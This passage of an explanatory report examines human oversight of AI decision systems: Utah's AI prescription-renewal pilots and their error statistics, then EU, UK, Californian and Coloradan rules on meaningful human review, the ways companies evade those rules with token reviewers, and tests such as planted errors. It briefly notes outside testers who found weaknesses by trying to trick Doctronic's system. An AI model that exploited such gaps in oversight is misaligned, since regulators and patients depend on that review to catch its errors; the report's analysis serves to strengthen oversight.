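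The change is a clear improvement, but 250 is still a small sample. If physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After another 1,000 reviews without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.24 percent. Both limits are for the whole group of drugs, and the limit for a single drug can be much higher. If only five of the 250 patients take a particular drug, the error rate for that drug could be as high as 45 percent even if all five decisions were correct.

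The original agreement also lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum. In a later agreement with another company, Legion Health, the Utah office requires a physician agreement rate above 98 percent on the first 250 requests and above 99 percent on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. With four disagreements in the first phase, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3.6 percent.

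### The dispute over Doctronic

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It wanted medical professionals to review any such proposal in advance and objected to refills without a new clinical assessment.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, but objected that the members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

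The reply reasonably answered the demand for immediate suspension, since a physician could still stop a dangerous renewal. But the board's argument was mainly about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing renewals. The two sides have since formed a working group. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

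The state also had some evidence that the pilot was safe. In an update after about three months, the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Three months is too short to show much about gradual harm, such as kidney damage from an unsuitable dose.

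### What the agreement rates measure

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations. For the remaining 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. They considered 31 percent of the AI's referrals too cautious.

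A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all the recommendations. Because the second physician reviewed only the first's objections, this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians each objected to a random 9 percent of cases, both would object to fewer than 1 percent, and the same method would give an agreement rate above 99 percent. In this study, both objected to 3 percent, which suggests that some of the objections had a common cause, perhaps the same missing test.

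Either figure would fail the standard Utah set for Legion, which shows how much the decision to reduce review depends on a threshold that Doctronic's agreement left blank. Doctronic's cases cover a different range of drugs, so the comparison doesn't show that its system is worse.

The State of Utah told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is encouraging for ordinary cases. But if two competent physicians disagree about roughly one case in ten, their rate of agreement with the AI can't show whether the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000. To find such mistakes, someone has to determine who was right when a physician and the AI disagreed.

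Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients whom it now refers unnecessarily. But the cases that physicians reviewed before the change would be weaker evidence about the errors of a less cautious system, so Utah would have good reason to restart the count of 250.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If those completed requests are the filled prescriptions that the state counts, at most two drug groups can have reached 250 prescriptions.

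In 13 of the renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns. If they reviewed every renewal the AI completed, those 13 were more than 2 percent of the total. The company has publicly reported 97 percent agreement and no adverse events. Physicians who review a renewal before it goes out can prevent harm, so the absence of adverse events under full review is partly due to their work and doesn't show what would happen without them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

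### The missing blood test

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (2026), a paper by medical researchers that Nonalgorithmic quotes, points out that public documents do not show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. The researchers write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, but recommended only encouraging patients to share the record or have a free video appointment, and asking those who decline why. A strict requirement would exclude some of the people the service could help most, since about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office also argued that ordinary care is often no better informed. Clinicians commonly work through queues of refill requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists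 can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

This is a fair comparison for a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine. But the memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in treating long-term conditions, which is what the pilot covers. It says the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests for safe use.

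The office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Three medicines that prevent blood clots would start with a 30-day supply, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The system could not release a refill without current laboratory values on file. Chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, would also require a blood test. Fixed rules like these are a safeguard outside the AI's control, and they cost much less than having a physician review every renewal.

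### Utah moves on to diagnosis

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will diagnose and treat acne, and Expect Fitness will provide physical therapy after childbirth. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

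The acne service goes further than a renewal service because no doctor has examined the patient or chosen the drug. The Utah office has responded with tighter controls. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Before moving to weekly review after the fact, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement over hundreds of cases, and the AI must not have missed any condition that requires it to stop, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. In the final stage, physicians review at least 10 percent of cases each month.

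Nolla's 95 percent threshold is lower than Legion's, although Nolla's AI has more to decide. The lower threshold is easier to defend because the system can prescribe only mild topical treatments, so a disagreement over which cream to use matters little. The rule against missed stopping conditions covers the errors that could do serious harm.

The new rules also automatically restore full physician review after a severe injury or critical system failure, which must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Doctronic's original agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but has no automatic return to review, so officials must decide whether an incident is serious enough to act on, and the company has a strong incentive to argue that it isn't.

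### What earns an AI system less review

The IDx-DR and MASAI trials used better methods of finding errors than asking whether a clinician agreed with the AI. In the IDx-DR trial, eye specialists had more detailed images than the software, and in MASAI, researchers waited to see who developed breast cancer. Both methods could reveal a mistake that the AI and an ordinary reviewer would both have made. Utah's physicians have mostly judged Doctronic's recommendations from the information that the AI collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the recommendations are right.

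The evidence also has to show how well the AI works without the check the regulator wants to remove. IDx-DR's trial used ordinary clinic staff and no specialist, just as the product does. MASAI supports one reading instead of two for most mammograms. A trial in which a physician approves every renewal is much weaker evidence for a service in which nobody does, unless someone records what the AI would have done alone and establishes whether it was right.

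Utah could do that for one drug at a time. For lisinopril, the state could require a kidney test for 300 randomly chosen patients whose renewals the AI has approved, at the company's expense, before the drug goes out. If none of the results would have changed the decision, the rate of that kind of error is probably below 1 percent, and the state could test more patients if it wanted a stricter limit. If several results would have changed the decision, the state should keep the test as a condition of renewal.

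## What laws now require, and how to tell real review from a signature

Utah can write its own conditions into each company's agreement. Most organisations that use AI for important decisions instead come under general laws, which require different things of the people involved. The table shows the main laws as of December 2026.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained staff can override or stop a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
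| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a remote biometric match | 2 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A human intervenes on request after certain fully automated decisions | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same, but the law permits more automated decisions | February 2026 |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies test and oversee their own high-impact AI | April 2026 |
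| California SB 1120 | A clinician makes any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | People can opt out of decisions made without human involvement, or appeal to a human | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | A reviewer corroborates an AI output before an employer fires or disciplines someone | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A human reviews an adverse decision on request | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

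### The ability to intervene

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The Act doesn't require a person to look at every decision, but the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system.

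Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the provider must build in a way to reverse a score, and the bank must appoint someone with the authority to use it. The article doesn't limit how many cases that person may handle in an hour.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most of the Act's remaining rules started to apply in August 2026, which is probably why some press reports still give that date.

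Lawmakers allowed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore still have no official standard for effective oversight.

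### Confirmation by two people

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Most of the benefit of a second officer depends on the requirement that the two verify each match "separately". She adds little protection if she usually goes along with her colleague's verdict, just as a second AI checker adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. The Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. An inspector can therefore confirm that two people were recorded, but not that each made their own judgement.

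EU or national law can waive the second confirmation in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception may remove the safeguard where a false match can lead to an arrest.

### A right to reach a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human may therefore review the decision only after it is made, and only if the person asks.

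Baum and Laux argue that Articles 14 and 22 call for different kinds of human involvement. An organisation can comply with either article and breach the other. A clerk who must sign every loan refusal but can't judge it is in the loop, so on a common reading the decision is no longer solely automated, but she is not the overseer that Article 14 describes. A supervisor who watches the same system and can reverse any refusal may satisfy Article 14, but the refusals she doesn't intervene in are still solely automated.

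The United Kingdom rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been allowed to make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. When such a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", they must tell people about it and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. People need to know about these safeguards to use them, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

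### A decision that a person must make

California's SB 1120 forbids a health insurer's software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. The insurer must also review the software's performance periodically. Software may still approve a request alone, which makes sense because an insurer saves money by refusing care and so already has a reason to look for unnecessary requests. For prescription renewals, the worrying error is wrongful approval, and a copy of this law would protect patients against wrongful refusal instead.

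The state's newer law on dismissals, SB 947, also specifies what the reviewer must do. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't, the employer may not use the output. This is better than requiring only a sign-off because the reviewer has to consult evidence that the system may not have had.

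The penalties are weak, however, at $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency in about a year at one Baltimore warehouse, where software generated the terminations and supervisors could override them. If a California employer dismissed 300 people without corroboration and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe at most $150,000. If proper corroboration takes four hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $240 per dismissal, so skipping it is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty is below 48 percent.

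The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 combines review with measurement for US federal agencies' own AI. Its requirements apply when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

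### How a token reviewer can remove the safeguards

Several of these laws apply only if no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, or if the AI output influences the decision enough. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who has no effect on the outcome.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan without human involvement. The applicant can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The bank then has a clerk click "confirm" on each refusal and argues that its decisions are no longer solely automated. If the argument succeeds, the applicant loses her right to have a human look at her case, even though the clerk never looked at it. Ben Wagner, a researcher quoted by SmarterArticles, calls this *quasi-automation*.

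California's privacy regulations try to prevent it by defining human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the tool falls outside the rules, and the business doesn't have to give notice before using it or offer an opt-out or an appeal. The law firm Littler tells employers that they can remove tools from the regulations entirely in this way, but adds that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

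The incentive would be good if regulators could reliably recognise real review, because a company could then avoid the paperwork only by giving people what the paperwork was meant to secure. But even a careful reviewer makes mistakes, and the person she wrongly refuses may then have no right to an explanation. SB 947 has a similar gap, because an employer can add a supervisor's brief comment and say that it relied only partly on the software, so that the duty to corroborate doesn't arise.

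A safer design ties the safeguards to the effect of the decision. If a lender used a score in refusing a loan, the applicant would get the same explanation and appeal no matter who signed the refusal. The AI Act comes closer to this because it classifies systems as high-risk largely by their purpose. According to Bauer, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't in practice overturn a system's output doesn't stop it from being high-risk.

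### What European courts and regulators have made of "meaningful"

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of the gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and sold them to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and it explained only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, and it might not know how the score was calculated.

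After this ruling, Article 22 can still apply to the score even if a bank employee makes the final decision. How strongly a lender draws on the score is a question of fact that a regulator can investigate with the lender's own data. If the bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a cut-off, and its staff can't explain the two exceptions, the score in effect determines the outcome.

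The largest penalty under Article 22 concerned a simpler case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings from passengers, and the drivers lost their income from the platform. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

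Because the regulator found no human involvement, it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question in 2023, when Uber said a specialist team had reviewed its decisions to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the team's role had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained how qualified its reviewers were. The outcome depended largely on how much Uber had to prove.

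The Dutch authority has since tried to define the standard in a 2025 draft. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft argued that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, adds that reviewers should see why the system flagged the person and have the time and standing to disagree. He also points out that the duty stays with the organisation that makes the decision, so a company can't pass it to its software supplier by contract.

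Enforcement has been slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 about a practice that had begun in 2018, and the fine came in 2026. Many people also don't know about the right. In a Dutch survey that PPC Land reports, almost 40 percent of respondents were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in. The rule may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. Under the proposed text, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

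### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has shifted the burden of proof to the organisation that uses the AI. Its law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central rule, which presumes that a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

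In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies candidates' work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption, but needs evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

The evidence that counts includes proof that the person deciding:

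- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct her own review
- had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the employer reached a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

An employer that can't rebut the presumption must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review, without AI assistance, within 45. The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

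This approach deals with the weakness that the Uber cases exposed. The employer controls the records, so under an ordinary burden of proof it benefits from keeping none. Under the presumption, missing records count against it. The trade association CCIA (2026) had asked for the opposite presumption, that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human "retains full decision authority". Employers could then have avoided the law by writing that authority into a job description.

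The rules still leave room for evasion. *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Law and the Workplace, advised employers to consider changing their tools so that the tools don't materially influence decisions. Some employers will do that by giving managers more information to review, others by having them tick a box that says they read the CV. A manager may also read the CV differently after seeing a low score, and her notes won't show it. The best record would be a provisional decision, time-stamped before the software displayed the score. Keeping this record costs almost nothing, and an employer would find it hard to create one afterwards.

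Nobody knows yet how the presumption will work in practice. The rules were not final in early December, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives businesses no basis for planning. The objection is fair, and people who rely on the law have as much reason as businesses to want the phrase defined.

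### What an inspector can see

Most of this evidence concerns procedure. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer could correct the AI when it fails. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that automation bias, or relying too much on the machine, is also hard to prove, because someone must first establish what the right decision was, and for many decisions that is difficult or impossible.

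Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company can pass even if its overseers miss most errors. In the second, researchers run an experiment to record how well overseers detect and correct bad outputs while monitoring the system for a set period. This measures whether oversight works, but it requires specialists in human behaviour, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Someone must also decide whether to repeat the experiment after each software update or change of staff.

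Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. Small companies would suffer most from the uncertainty because they can't afford a compliance department.

### Four tests of real review

A regulator can use evidence from reviewers' ordinary work as a middle option between a checklist and a full experiment. A company that wants to pass without really reviewing decisions can manipulate any test based on this evidence, though some tests are harder to manipulate than others.

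| Test | How a company can game it | How a regulator can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | Grant it on paper but make disagreement slow or risky | Compare the steps needed to agree and to disagree, and interview reviewers |
| Time per case | Leave files open on the screen | Divide paid hours by cases decided |
| Override rate compared with the error rate | Overrule harmless cases to fill a quota | Have experts judge a sample of the overrides |
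| Catch rate on planted errors | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers | Choose the errors and the timing independently |

**Authority** is the easiest of the four to document, but by itself it is the weakest evidence of real review. If a reviewer can approve a refusal with one click but needs a 20-minute form and her manager's consent to reverse it, she will seldom use her authority. A regulator should also find out what happened to reviewers who often disagreed. The test is still worth applying first, because the other three are irrelevant if the reviewer can't change the result.

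**Time per case** can rule out real review, but a company that passes this test has shown only that its staff had time to think. If three reviewers each work eight hours and approve 2,880 cases between them, they have spent an average of 30 seconds on each. The figures come from payroll and the number of decisions, so software logs can't change the result.

**The override rate** is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. The reviewers in the break-even example catch 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrule 1 percent of correct decisions. If the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, they overrule about 2.2 percent of its decisions. A reviewer who overruled one decision in 45 at random would have the same rate but catch only about 2 percent of the errors. Colorado's willingness to count decisions that depart from the AI's output could encourage companies to overrule a few just to have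 them on record.

A record with no overrides can be strong evidence of a rubber stamp, but only if the AI errs fairly often. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and never overrule a correct decision. If the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, the chance that they overrule nothing in 500 cases is about 0.2 percent. If it errs in 0.2 percent, the chance is about 55 percent and the same record is weak evidence, so the test becomes less useful as the AI improves. The regulator also has to know the error rate, which requires a sampled audit.

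**Planted errors** avoid that problem because the tester knows how many errors there are and the right answer to each. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true catch rate probably lies between 46 and 72 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53–67 percent. In a case like Uber's, the tester could resubmit old fraud flags against drivers the company later cleared, and put the evidence that cleared them where a reviewer who looked would find it.

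A company that designs its own test will tend to plant mistakes that anyone would notice, or give the cases to its best reviewer. An outside auditor can draw the mistakes from the system's real past errors, spread them across all reviewers and keep the dates secret. But reviewers catch more errors when errors are common. If even an auditor's test raises the frequency of errors from one case in 500 to one in 50, the measured catch rate will be reliable only while the planting continues, and will overstate how many errors the same people catch afterward.

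The method also needs cases with a right answer. An auditor can't plant a wrong judgement about which of two good candidates would fit a team better, for example. To test for discrimination, an auditor could plant pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's sex and see whether reviewers treat them alike. But Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that can't all be met at once, so someone has to choose one before testing.

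### Duties of procedure and duties of result

Rules that require a procedure are easier to enforce. An inspector can tell from records that nobody looked at a decision or that a required second signature is missing. The Dutch authority could fine Uber without working out how many of the deactivated drivers had committed fraud. But the easier a procedure is to verify, the easier it usually is to perform without thinking, and a regulator that checks only whether the procedure was followed will mostly catch companies that had nobody sign off on decisions.

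A duty of result, such as a minimum catch rate, takes more work to set up because the regulator needs a required rate, a sample of cases and reliable answers for those cases. The regulator then no longer has to guess what reviewers were thinking. If a company's reviewers catch 12 of 50 fairly chosen errors, their true catch rate is very probably below 40 percent, even if they all hold training certificates.

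None of the laws in the table sets a minimum catch rate. Lawmakers could get much of the benefit of one by requiring deployers to let an independent auditor plant errors and to report the results. Failure to run the test would be as easy to prove as a missing signature, and the results would show whether the people signing catch errors. Lawmakers could also add a Colorado-style presumption, so that a company with no test results could not claim that its review was real. Where decisions have no agreed right answer, regulators will have to rely on procedure. They should require the procedures that are hardest to fake, such as a judgement recorded before the AI's output appears, reasons that refer to evidence the system did not have, and a conversation with the person affected.
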